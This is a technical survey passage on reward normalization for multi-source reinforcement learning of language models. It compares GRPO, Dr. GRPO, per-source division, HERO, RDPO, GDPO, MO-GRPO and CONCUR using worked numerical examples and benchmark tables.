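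Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the three algorithms as different treatments of $\sigma_x$, the standard deviation of rewards across responses to a prompt. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, $\sigma_x$ is exactly the size of the training update. Without the division, the prompts whose rewards vary most therefore have the most influence.

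For a verifier source, the choice may not matter much. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards and at most 16 responses, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24. It is also at most 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of only about two. This may be why *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing per group, dividing per minibatch and not dividing at all.

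Continuous rewards have no such lower limit. In the control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, dividing per group made almost no difference in most settings, but it worsened results in one version of a pendulum task. There, the division gave starting positions with nearly constant returns as much weight as those that offered the most to learn from.

Reward-model scores have the same problem, and the division also amplifies their noise when the scores in a group are nearly tied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses in chat training with a reward model, but had little effect on math with right-or-wrong scores.

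In a mixed run, the chat source benefits most from removing the division, but its raw reward scale can then overwhelm the other sources.

### Dividing by one number for the whole batch

Dividing every advantage by the batch's standard deviation keeps the total size of the update steady. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of math problems solved with tools, standardizes advantages over the batch and then rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. Because a batch contains more samples than a single group, its standard deviation stays stable even when the answers in most groups are nearly all right or all wrong.

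That works well for a single source. In a mixed run, a shared divisor like the one in TRL's batch option changes the size of every advantage but not the balance between sources. If a batch contains only math groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical advantage after division is 1. If half the batch is chat with a standard deviation of 4, the divisor rises to 2.85 and the typical math advantage falls to 0.18, although the math rewards have not changed.

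A fixed divisor for each source does change the balance, and developers can set it by sampling responses from the starting model and measuring the within-group spread. But the balance will drift as the model improves. With a divisor of 8, the two sources start out equal. If the model later gets 90% of its answers right on every math prompt, the standard deviation of the math groups falls to 0.3 and chat's share rises to 74%. A developer may want this, since there is less left to learn from the math prompts, but chat's share also rises if chat scores become more spread out.

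### Dividing by one number for each source

Dividing per source corrects the scale without making all prompts within the source count equally. The divisor can be the root mean square of the group standard deviations,

$$\sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{x \in s} \sigma_x^2}.$$

With $G-1$ in the denominator of each variance, the squared advantages of a source then add up to

$$\sum_{x \in s} \frac{(G-1)\,\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_s^2} = n_s (G-1),$$

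so its update share equals its share of the prompts. Within the source, a prompt with more varied rewards still counts more.

The drawback is that a source keeps its share even when the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Suppose every answer is correct in 90% of the math groups, and rewards in the rest vary as much as before. The divisor shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the advantages in the remaining groups become 3.2 times as large. If rewards within those groups vary only because the reference answers are wrong, the run amplifies the errors.

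*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a training recipe for questions about long documents, uses a slightly different divisor. The team subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of all the source's rewards in the batch. This pooled variance includes differences between prompts:

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2 \approx \text{average of } \sigma_x^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_x.$$

If the model gets half of a source's prompts right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the within-group variance is 0.09 but the pooled variance is 0.25. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation then makes the source's mean squared advantage only 36% of what it would be with the root mean square. For a source with $p = 0.5$ on every prompt, the two divisors are equal. The pooled divisor thus gives larger advantages to sources whose prompts are about equally difficult, regardless of their reward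 scale.

The team tested three divisors on a 4-billion-parameter model. In the balanced runs, each batch had the same number of prompts from each of five sources. The table shows the average over six benchmarks and the score on one of them, MRCR, which tests retrieval from long inputs and gives partial credit.

| Training | Average | MRCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79 | 39.85 |
| Random sampling, divide per group | 56.07 | 40.90 |
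| Balanced sampling, divide per group | 56.86 | 51.66 |
| Balanced sampling, divide per batch | 57.45 | 48.43 |
| Balanced sampling, divide per source | 58.62 | 53.23 |

With balanced sampling, dividing per source scored 1.8 points higher overall than dividing per group and 1.2 points higher than dividing per batch. About two thirds of the lead over dividing per batch came from MRCR, and dividing per source did worse than dividing per batch on two of the six benchmarks.

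*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), another long-document recipe, removed balanced sampling and source-level division together, and its average fell from 57.58 to 56.05. The drop therefore does not show how much the division alone contributed.

### Nine metrics in one run

*GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested source-level division on a more varied mixture. Its 22,965 training examples about long documents come from nine sources, each with its own metric.

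| Metric | What it measures | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer equals the reference | 34.4% |
| Accuracy | Whether the multiple-choice answer is right | 29.6% |
| F1 | Balance between finding all correct items and avoiding wrong ones | 15.1% |
| Math verification | Whether the result is mathematically equivalent to the reference | 13.3% |
| Intersection over union | Overlap between extracted and reference data | 4.1% |
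| Substring match | Whether fragments of text match | 1.6% |
| Pairwise comparison | How well the order of pairs of items matches | 0.8% |
| NDCG | Quality of a ranking, with more weight on the top places | 0.5% |
| ROUGE-L | Shared word sequences between a summary and a reference | 0.5% |

All these scores lie between 0 and 1, but their spreads can still differ. Among scores in this range with a given mean $m$, the largest possible variance is $m(1-m)$, and right-or-wrong scores always reach it. F1 can therefore have a larger average spread only if the model's success rates on the right-or-wrong prompts are closer to 0 or 1 than its mean F1 scores are on the other prompts. Lv and colleagues expect continuous metrics such as F1 to vary more than right-or-wrong ones, and so to dominate unless scores are divided by their spread, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Developers need to measure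 the spread because they can't infer it from the type of metric.

Lv and colleagues use the root-mean-square divisor. They ran the model once over the data and computed the mean absolute advantage of each source under three methods. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of these nine values divided by their mean, measures how unequal the sources are.

| Method | Coefficient of variation across sources |
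|---|---|
| No division | 0.54 |
| Divide per group | 0.34 |
| Divide per source | 0.18 |

Dividing per group leaves some inequality because groups whose rewards are all equal have zero advantages, and some sources have more of these groups. Even dividing per source doesn't bring the coefficient to zero, because it equalizes squared rather than absolute advantages. For right-or-wrong scores with the same probability $p$ of a correct answer on every prompt, the mean absolute advantage is 1 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.6 at $p = 0.1$.

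Dividing per source is the same as dividing per group when a source has only one prompt in the batch, because $\sigma_s$ then equals $\sigma_x$. This is a problem for the smallest sources because each batch draws prompts in proportion to source size, and a batch of 128 prompts contains 0.7 ranking prompts on average. Balanced sampling avoids this, and so would a running average of $\sigma_s$ over many batches.

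The full method, TMN-Reweight, also weights prompts by difficulty. For each prompt, the code computes the share $\hat p$ of responses whose reward exceeds a threshold and sets $w = e^{0.5 - \hat p}$. It then multiplies positive advantages by $w$ and negative ones by $1/w$. The goal is to reinforce rare successes on hard prompts and put less weight on repeated successes on easy ones.

For right-or-wrong scores, the weighting does something else on average. The expected gradient depends only on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers, and the weighting multiplies this gap by

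$$w(1-p) + \frac{p}{w}.$$

This factor is 1 at $p = 1/2$ and about 1.5 at $p = 1/16$ and $p = 15/16$. The weighting therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts back part of the extra influence that source-level division had removed.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average over six benchmarks from 62.2 to 63.0. The model scored 53.0 before training.

| Benchmark | GRPO | TMN-Reweight |
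|---|---|---|
| DocMath | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| LongBench-V2 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| Frames | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| MRCR | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| CorpusQA | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| LongBench (question answering) | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Average | 62.2 | 63.0 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from CorpusQA, which requires combining information from many documents. The average across the other five benchmarks hardly changed. Plain GRPO did better in all three tests on inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. No run used the source-level divisor without the difficulty weighting, so the 0.8 points can't be attributed to the divisor.

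Results also varied surprisingly widely with the threshold, $\alpha\mu_x + (1-\alpha)\mu_s$, where $\mu_s$ is the source's mean reward. For right-or-wrong scores, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same $\hat p$, so $\alpha$ has no effect on at least 77% of the examples. Yet the average ranged from 61.3 to 63.0 across four values of $\alpha$, and two of the four did worse than plain GRPO. Either the results depend heavily on the remaining examples, or much of the variation is due to chance.

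The data mattered much more than the divisor. With plain GRPO, training on the new dataset gave an average of 62.2, compared with 56.1 for the QwenLong-L1.5 data. The evidence for dividing per source is consistent across the long-document studies, but the gains are small.

### Putting scores in a fixed range

Another approach is to convert all scores to a common range, such as 0 to 1. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, do this by linearly rescaling their reward-model scores. They can then write rules that compare components. For example, when the rubric score is below 0.5, they cap the reward-model score at the rubric score, so a response can't make up for breaking the rubric by sounding good.

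Bounded rescaling limits how far apart two rewards can be, but it doesn't control how far apart they usually are. If a few extreme scores determine the range, the typical differences become tiny. A range chosen before training may also become outdated. In one experiment by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, training on a reward model alone raised its average score from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Clipping the scores at a limit of, say, 20 would have made most of the later responses look equal. (The responses had not improved. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.)

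*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores for search agents trained with PPO. One rates each step from 0 to 1, and the other is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a step is their sum minus 1, so it ranges from −1 to 0 in a failed attempt and from 0 to 1 in a successful one. Subtracting 1 centers the rewards only if both scores average one half.

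Comparisons can also produce bounded scores directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use a judge to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt on one criterion at a time. Each response's score is its share of wins. They train on these scores using Dr. GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation.

The spread of such win rates is fairly predictable. If a judge ranks eight responses consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. This is close enough to a verifier's 0.5 that neither source would dominate. However, the spread is the same whether the best response is far better than the worst or only slightly better. If the judge picks winners at random, the typical spread is still 0.19, so noise alone can produce more than half the spread of a consistent ranking.

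### Reward-model scores inside a verifier's bands

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses a verifier to set broad levels and a reward model to rank responses within each level. The code splits the responses to a prompt into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. It then rescales the reward-model scores separately in each set:

$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, t_i & \text{if the verifier rejects response } i,\\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, t_i & \text{if it accepts response } i, \end{cases} \qquad t_i = \frac{q_i - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}.$$

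Here $q_i$ is the reward-model score, and $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same set. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected responses get between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. An accepted response therefore always ranks above a rejected one, even when its reward-model score is much lower. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for easy-to-verify problems and 0.1 for hard-to-verify or mixed problems.

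In this example, two groups each have four responses with reward-model scores of 5, 1, 3 and −1. The verifier accepts the first two responses in one group and rejects all four in the other.

| Verifier's decisions | HERO rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first two | 1.05, 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| Rejects all four | 0.05, −0.017, 0.017, −0.05 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 |

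In the mixed group, the reward model has only a small effect. When the verifier rejects every response, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales the reward differences up to full size, however narrow the band is, and the reward model determines the whole update. As with VeriGate, this helps only if the reward model ranks better wrong answers above worse ones. Without the division, the narrow band would keep these updates small.

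Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 math problems that were easy for the verifier to check, 2,000 that were hard, or 1,000 of each. Each cell in the table gives the average score on four easy-to-verify benchmarks, then the average on two hard-to-verify ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
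|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every case. Its lead was smallest on the hard-to-verify problems, where the verifier contributes least. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model and mixed problems, HERO scored 40.2 and 33.2, compared with 35.6 and 30.1 for the reward model and 35.4 and 28.2 for the verifier.

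Simply adding the two scores did not work nearly as well. With three different weights for the verifier, the average on the easy-to-verify benchmarks was between 55.9 and 58.7, about the same as with the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems, the weighted sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, while HERO scored 73.2.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that rises with the spread of the reward-model scores. With the weight, the average on the easy-to-verify benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score rose from 69.4 to 73.2. Standard GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel a factor shared by the whole group, so the weight can only have caused these gains if the code applied it after the division or skipped that step. Even without the weight, HERO did better than the weighted sums.

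HERO's bands depend on the verifier's accuracy. On a set of hard-to-verify responses, the rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. HERO places those right answers in the lower band, and the reward model can't move them to the upper one. The method also doesn't apply to tasks without a verifier, such as writing a birthday speech. It matches the scales of two scorers on the same response, so a run that also includes chat still needs a way to compare the chat scores with the math scores.

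### Quantile scores

Dividing by a standard deviation leaves the shape of the score distribution unchanged, so one outlier can dominate a group. Bai and colleagues replace the division with a method based on ranks and the gaps between them. This method is part of RDPO (Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization), which they used to train Meituan's LongCat-Flash model on math, code, instruction following and writing.

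For each reward component, the code sorts the scores in a group and compresses the gaps between neighbors:

$$g_j = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the interquartile range of that component over the batch, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The constant $\beta$ controls the compression. The code divides the gaps by their sum, uses them to place the responses at positions $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and converts each position to the matching point on a normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}(u_i)$.

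This example uses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 20, with $\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}} = 1$. It spreads the positions from 0.1 to 0.9 because a position of 0 or 1 would give an infinite advantage.

| Score | Standardized | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −1.28 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.36 |
| 20 | +1.73 | +1.28 |

The outlier accounts for half of the total absolute advantage after standardization, but only 35% with quantile scores. Quantile scores also widen the differences among the other three responses, which helps if those differences reflect real quality.

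Quantile scores don't solve the problem of near-ties. The code divides the gaps between scores by their sum, which removes the source's scale but also the information about how much the responses differed. As a result, the lowest and highest responses always land at the same two positions. For example, scores of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 become −1.28, 0, 0 and +1.28, almost the same as under GRPO.

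The sources still have different variances at this point. With the same end positions, eight right and eight wrong answers have a variance of 1.64, while 16 evenly spaced scores have a variance of 0.52. RDPO corrects for this in its next step, whitening. Each source has its own two or three components, such as correctness and length for math. The code keeps a running estimate of the components' covariance matrix. It multiplies the vector of quantile scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the part of that matrix for the components the source has, and then adds up the results. Components that a source lacks don't enter the calculation, so missing scores don't need to be filled in.

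If the covariance estimate is accurate, the whitened components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of their sum equals the number of components. Writing has three components and the other sources have two, so a writing prompt's squared advantages are about 1.5 times those of a math prompt. If every source had the same number of prompts, writing would account for 33% of the update and each other source for 22%. The final batch-wide standardization doesn't change these proportions if the sources have equal averages. To give the sources equal shares, a developer would have to divide each sum by the square root of its number of components.

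On LongCat-Flash, RDPO did better than GRPO mainly on writing and open-ended prompts.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| WritingBench | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 66.4 | 68.5 | 67.8 |
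| LiveCodeBench (code) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |

The larger weight on writing prompts may explain some of this pattern. In an earlier test on a smaller model, however, RDPO lowered the creative-writing score from 30.1 to 21.5, while GRPO lowered it to 26.1. Quantile scores without whitening gave 27.5, and whitening without quantile scores gave 25.2. On IFEval, the combination scored highest in the same test, at 83.6, compared with 81.7 for quantile scores alone, 81.3 for whitening alone and 78.6 for GDPO, which standardizes each component instead. The LongCat-Flash comparison has no GDPO run, so RDPO's gains there could come largely from scaling the components separately, regardless of the scaling method.

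## Normalizing each reward component before adding them

Unlike GRPO, GDPO standardizes each reward component within the group before adding the components together, so a component with a wide range of raw scores no longer dominates the total. In a run that mixes fully and partially scored examples, those with fewer components also contribute a smaller share of the update than under GRPO.

### Why a standardized sum loses information

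*GDPO* illustrates the problem using two responses to one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Each response's total reward is then 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With only two responses, standardizing the total reward preserves which response scored higher but not by how much. GDPO gives a response twice as much advantage for scoring higher on both rewards as for scoring higher on only one.

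GDPO also doesn't always separate responses that reach the same total in different ways, though the paper describes it as doing so. In the paper's example, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1. With equal weights, the standardized scores of 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 cancel, and GDPO gives all three responses zero advantage, as GRPO does. The scores stop canceling only if the weights differ.

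For response $i$ and component $k$, the calculation is

$$z_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad u_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}, \qquad A_i = \frac{u_i - \bar u}{\sigma_u + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the component's mean and standard deviation within the group, while $\bar u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of $u$ over the whole batch. Each component's standardized scores add up to zero in every group, so $\bar u$ is zero unless the code has removed some responses. The batch step therefore only divides all the advantages by the same number. This keeps them from growing as developers add rewards, and some of the paper's runs failed to converge without it.

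In the running example, a lead of 0.4 in style therefore becomes 0.89 in both the math and chat groups before the batch step. Under GRPO, the same lead counted five times as much in the chat group as in the math group.

### Tool calling and math

In its first test, *GDPO* trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call tools. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. The other rated the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

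| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The model trained without the division never learned the format. Dropping the division doesn't change the relative weight of format and correctness within a group, so the failure must come from how much weight each group gets. Rewards vary little in groups whose responses differ only in format, so without the division these groups probably had too little influence.

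The math test used two rewards, each 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows results on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
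| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods shortened the answers and reduced accuracy, but GDPO reduced it less. On the other four benchmarks, GDPO was always more accurate with the smallest model, but GRPO was at least as accurate in five of the eight comparisons with the two larger models. GDPO kept more answers within the length limit in every case.

Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect. With that rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME reached 57.7% under GDPO and 53.3% under GRPO. GDPO's score rose by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9-point gap between GDPO and GRPO with the original reward. The share of answers over the limit also rose, to 12.3% under GDPO and 29.2% under GRPO.

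In other teams' comparisons, GDPO's lead is smaller or absent. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four coding models on seven rewards. Average scores for GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest. On the small model that Bai and colleagues used to test RDPO, GDPO beat GRPO by about two points on IFEval but trailed it by about two on creative writing.

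### MO-GRPO and the role of scale

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardizing each reward component before adding them, without the batch step. It proves that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, a component's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each component first makes both correlations 0.71.

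The MO-GRPO translation experiments show that adding raw scores can fail badly. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Before training, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO on the summed raw scores raised this to 68.7%, because text in another language could score well on readability. Training with MO-GRPO instead reduced it from 14.7% to 5.6%.

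Two further tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from putting the rewards on a reasonable scale. In the first, on Japanese translation, the team standardized each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation measured on older data. This also kept the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. In the second, the team added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. GRPO's translations then beat the untrained model's in 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. The statistics differed between translation datasets, however, so fixed scales can be wrong for new data.

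Ichihara and colleagues did not test three or more rewards on a realistic task. Their method also gives all components equal weight, which they note is unsuitable when one component matters more than another, as safety might matter more than style.

### Examples with fewer components count for less

In the opening example's table, a group in which only one reward differs gets advantages half as large as a group in which both differ in the same direction. A partially scored group, which is missing one of the two rewards, can therefore never get the larger advantages.

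The general rule follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose every observed component varies within the group, and let $\rho_{kl}$ be the correlation between components $k$ and $l$ across its responses. The variance of the summed scores $u_i$ is

$$V = \sum_{k \in O} w_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\, \rho_{kl},$$

and the squared scores in the group add up to $(G-1)V$. With weights of 1 and no correlation, $V$ equals the number of observed components, $m$. Ichihara and colleagues have the same quantity in their theorem, as the number of rewards plus the sum of their correlations.

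The table applies this formula to a batch with equal numbers of groups from two sources. Source B has one component, and all weights are 1.

| Components of source A | $V$ for A | A's update share | B's update share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, uncorrelated | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Three, uncorrelated | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Two, correlated at 0.75 | 3.5 | 78% | 22% |
| Two, identical | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Two, correlated at −0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

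The batch step doesn't change these shares. They are derived rather than measured in a training run, and real shares will differ because components often don't vary in some groups.

A developer who wants examples with less feedback to count for less can't rely on this formula, because it doesn't measure how much feedback an example has. A second judge that always agrees with the first adds no information, but it doubles the source's advantages and raises that source's share from 50% to 80%. Two judges that often disagree might provide more information without changing the share.

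### Possible repairs

The next table shows the two-component source's share of the update under some simple corrections on the same batch. This share would be 50% if all prompts counted equally.

| Correction | Uncorrelated | Correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 78% |
| Divide by $m$ | 33% | 47% |
| Divide by $\sqrt{m}$ | 50% | 64% |
| Divide by $\sqrt{V}$ in each group | 50% | 50% |
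| Normalize the batch separately for each source | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the $m$ standardized components divides their sum by $m$, which makes the standard deviation of the result less than 1 unless the components are perfectly correlated. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{m}$ gives a standard deviation of 1 only if they are uncorrelated.

Dividing each group by its own $\sqrt{V}$ equalizes the shares, but it standardizes the sum after the components have already been standardized. A group with totals of 0 and 1 and a group with totals of 0 and 2 would again get the same advantages, ±0.71, which is the loss of information that GDPO was meant to prevent. The division also amplifies groups in which the components conflict. With a correlation of −0.9, $V$ is only 0.2, so the small signal left after the components cancel becomes 2.2 times as large.

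Normalizing the batch separately for each source avoids both problems because all of a source's groups share one divisor. For example, the math source might have one group with totals of 0 and 2 and another with totals of 0 and 1, while the chat source has two groups with a single varying score.

| Group | GDPO | Divided by $\sqrt{V}$ per group | Normalized per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, totals 0 and 2 | ±1.41 | ±0.71 | ±0.89 |
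| Math, totals 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.45 |
| Chat, both groups | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| Chat's update share | 29% | 50% | 50% |

The math group in which both rewards differ still gets advantages twice as large as the other math group's. This looks like the best of these repairs if sources should count in proportion to their prompts, but it has the same drawbacks as dividing rewards per source.

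CorrGRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, is related to the per-group repair. It divides by the square root of the summed correlations but keeps the raw total reward, minus its mean, in the numerator:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}.$$

In their coding tests, this raised the average score over GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It wouldn't balance a mixed run by itself. For an example with one component, the correlations sum to 1, so the formula only subtracts the mean, and the score's raw scale determines its influence.

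### A component that doesn't vary acts like a missing one

If all responses to a prompt get the same score on a component, its standard deviation is zero and the code sets its standardized scores to zero. The component then adds nothing to $u_i$, as if it were missing for the whole group. For example, when every answer to a math prompt is correct, the group is in effect partially scored, and only style or length can still contribute to $u_i$.

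A source's update share can therefore change during training even if no scores are missing. As the model solves more of the math problems, more groups lose their correctness signal, and the batch step gives the remaining informative groups larger advantages. If only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch have nonzero scores and the rest stay in the calculation, the batch standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{M/B}$. When three quarters of the groups are at zero, the standard deviation halves and the advantages in the other groups double.

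A component that is almost constant has the opposite effect, because standardizing scales even a tiny difference up to full size, as it does with near-tied totals under GRPO. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender models, calculates the effect for groups of eight. If seven rewards are equal and one is slightly higher, that response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the gap. One success and seven failures would produce the same advantages.

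Weng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the group mean and multiplying by a fixed factor of 6. In a diagnostic run, this version improved faster than one that divided by the group's standard deviation and reached a higher peak on IFEval.

Another approach reduces a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each GDPO weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the component's average score in the batch on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward that averages 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05, and a correctness reward that averages 0.5 gets a factor of 0.5. In their main math tests, correctness was higher than under GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, each based on a single training run.

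Counting missing scores as zeros would distort this correction. Suppose correctness averages 0.9 on math, and chat responses, which have no correctness score, make up half the batch. Including them as zeros halves the average to 0.45, so the factor is 0.55 instead of 0.1. The average has to include only responses that have the score.

### When 0.01 of length outweighs a wrong answer

The problem with nearly constant components is worst when the main reward no longer varies within a group, so a minor one dominates. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a run with equal numbers of prompts from four tasks. All rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a weight of 1.

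| Task | Main reward | Auxiliary rewards | Other reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Correct answer, 0 or 1 | Length | None |
| Code | Share of tests passed | Length | None |
| Instruction following | Share of criteria met, checked by a program | Length | Judge's score on one more criterion |
| Writing | Share of rubric criteria met, decided by a judge | Length, reward-model score | None |

The length reward is 1 up to a reference length for the prompt and falls to 0 at twice that length. The run uses the same kind of cap as Bai and colleagues. An auxiliary reward can't exceed a main reward that is below 0.5, so a wrong math answer gets no credit for being short.

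This rule doesn't protect the main reward once GDPO standardizes the components. Consider two math groups of eight responses.

| Group | Response | Summed score before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| All eight correct, one with a length score 0.01 lower | The slightly longer response | −2.47 |
| Four correct with full length scores, four wrong | Each wrong response | −1.87 |

When every answer in a group is correct, length is the only reward that varies, so after normalization an answer that is slightly too long gets a larger penalty than a wrong answer in another group. Late in a GDPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model, 16% of the math groups used for the update contained only correct answers.

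On writing tasks, the auxiliary rewards caused a different problem. The main reward varied, but the auxiliaries increasingly gave higher scores to responses that it ranked lower. Leng and colleagues measured the share of an auxiliary's squared standardized scores that would have to be removed for it to agree with the main reward's order. Over the run, this share rose from 29% to 60% for the length reward and from 22% to 51% for the reward-model score.

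### Restoring the order of the main reward

CONCUR changes the standardized scores of each auxiliary reward as little as possible, subject to two conditions. A response with a higher main reward can't get a lower auxiliary score, and all responses with the maximum main reward must get the same auxiliary score. For the standardized auxiliary scores $z$ of a group, it finds

$$\hat z = \underset{v \in C}{\arg\min}\; \lVert v - z \rVert^2,$$

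where $C$ is the set of scores that meet both conditions.

The code first takes the responses that have the maximum main reward and replaces each one's auxiliary score with the group's average. It then sorts all the responses from lowest to highest main reward. Wherever a response has a higher auxiliary score than the next one, the code replaces both scores with their average, repeating this until no response has a higher auxiliary score than the next.

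| Response | Share of tests passed | Length score | Standardized | After averaging at the maximum | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.26 | −1.26 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.63 | +0.63 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.95 | +0.32 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.32 | +0.32 | +0.42 |

Length no longer favors response 2 over response 4, which passes twice as many tests, or distinguishes between the two perfect programs. CONCUR then adds the changed scores to the other components and normalizes over the batch, as in GDPO. It doesn't standardize the changed scores again, because that would scale small remaining differences back up.

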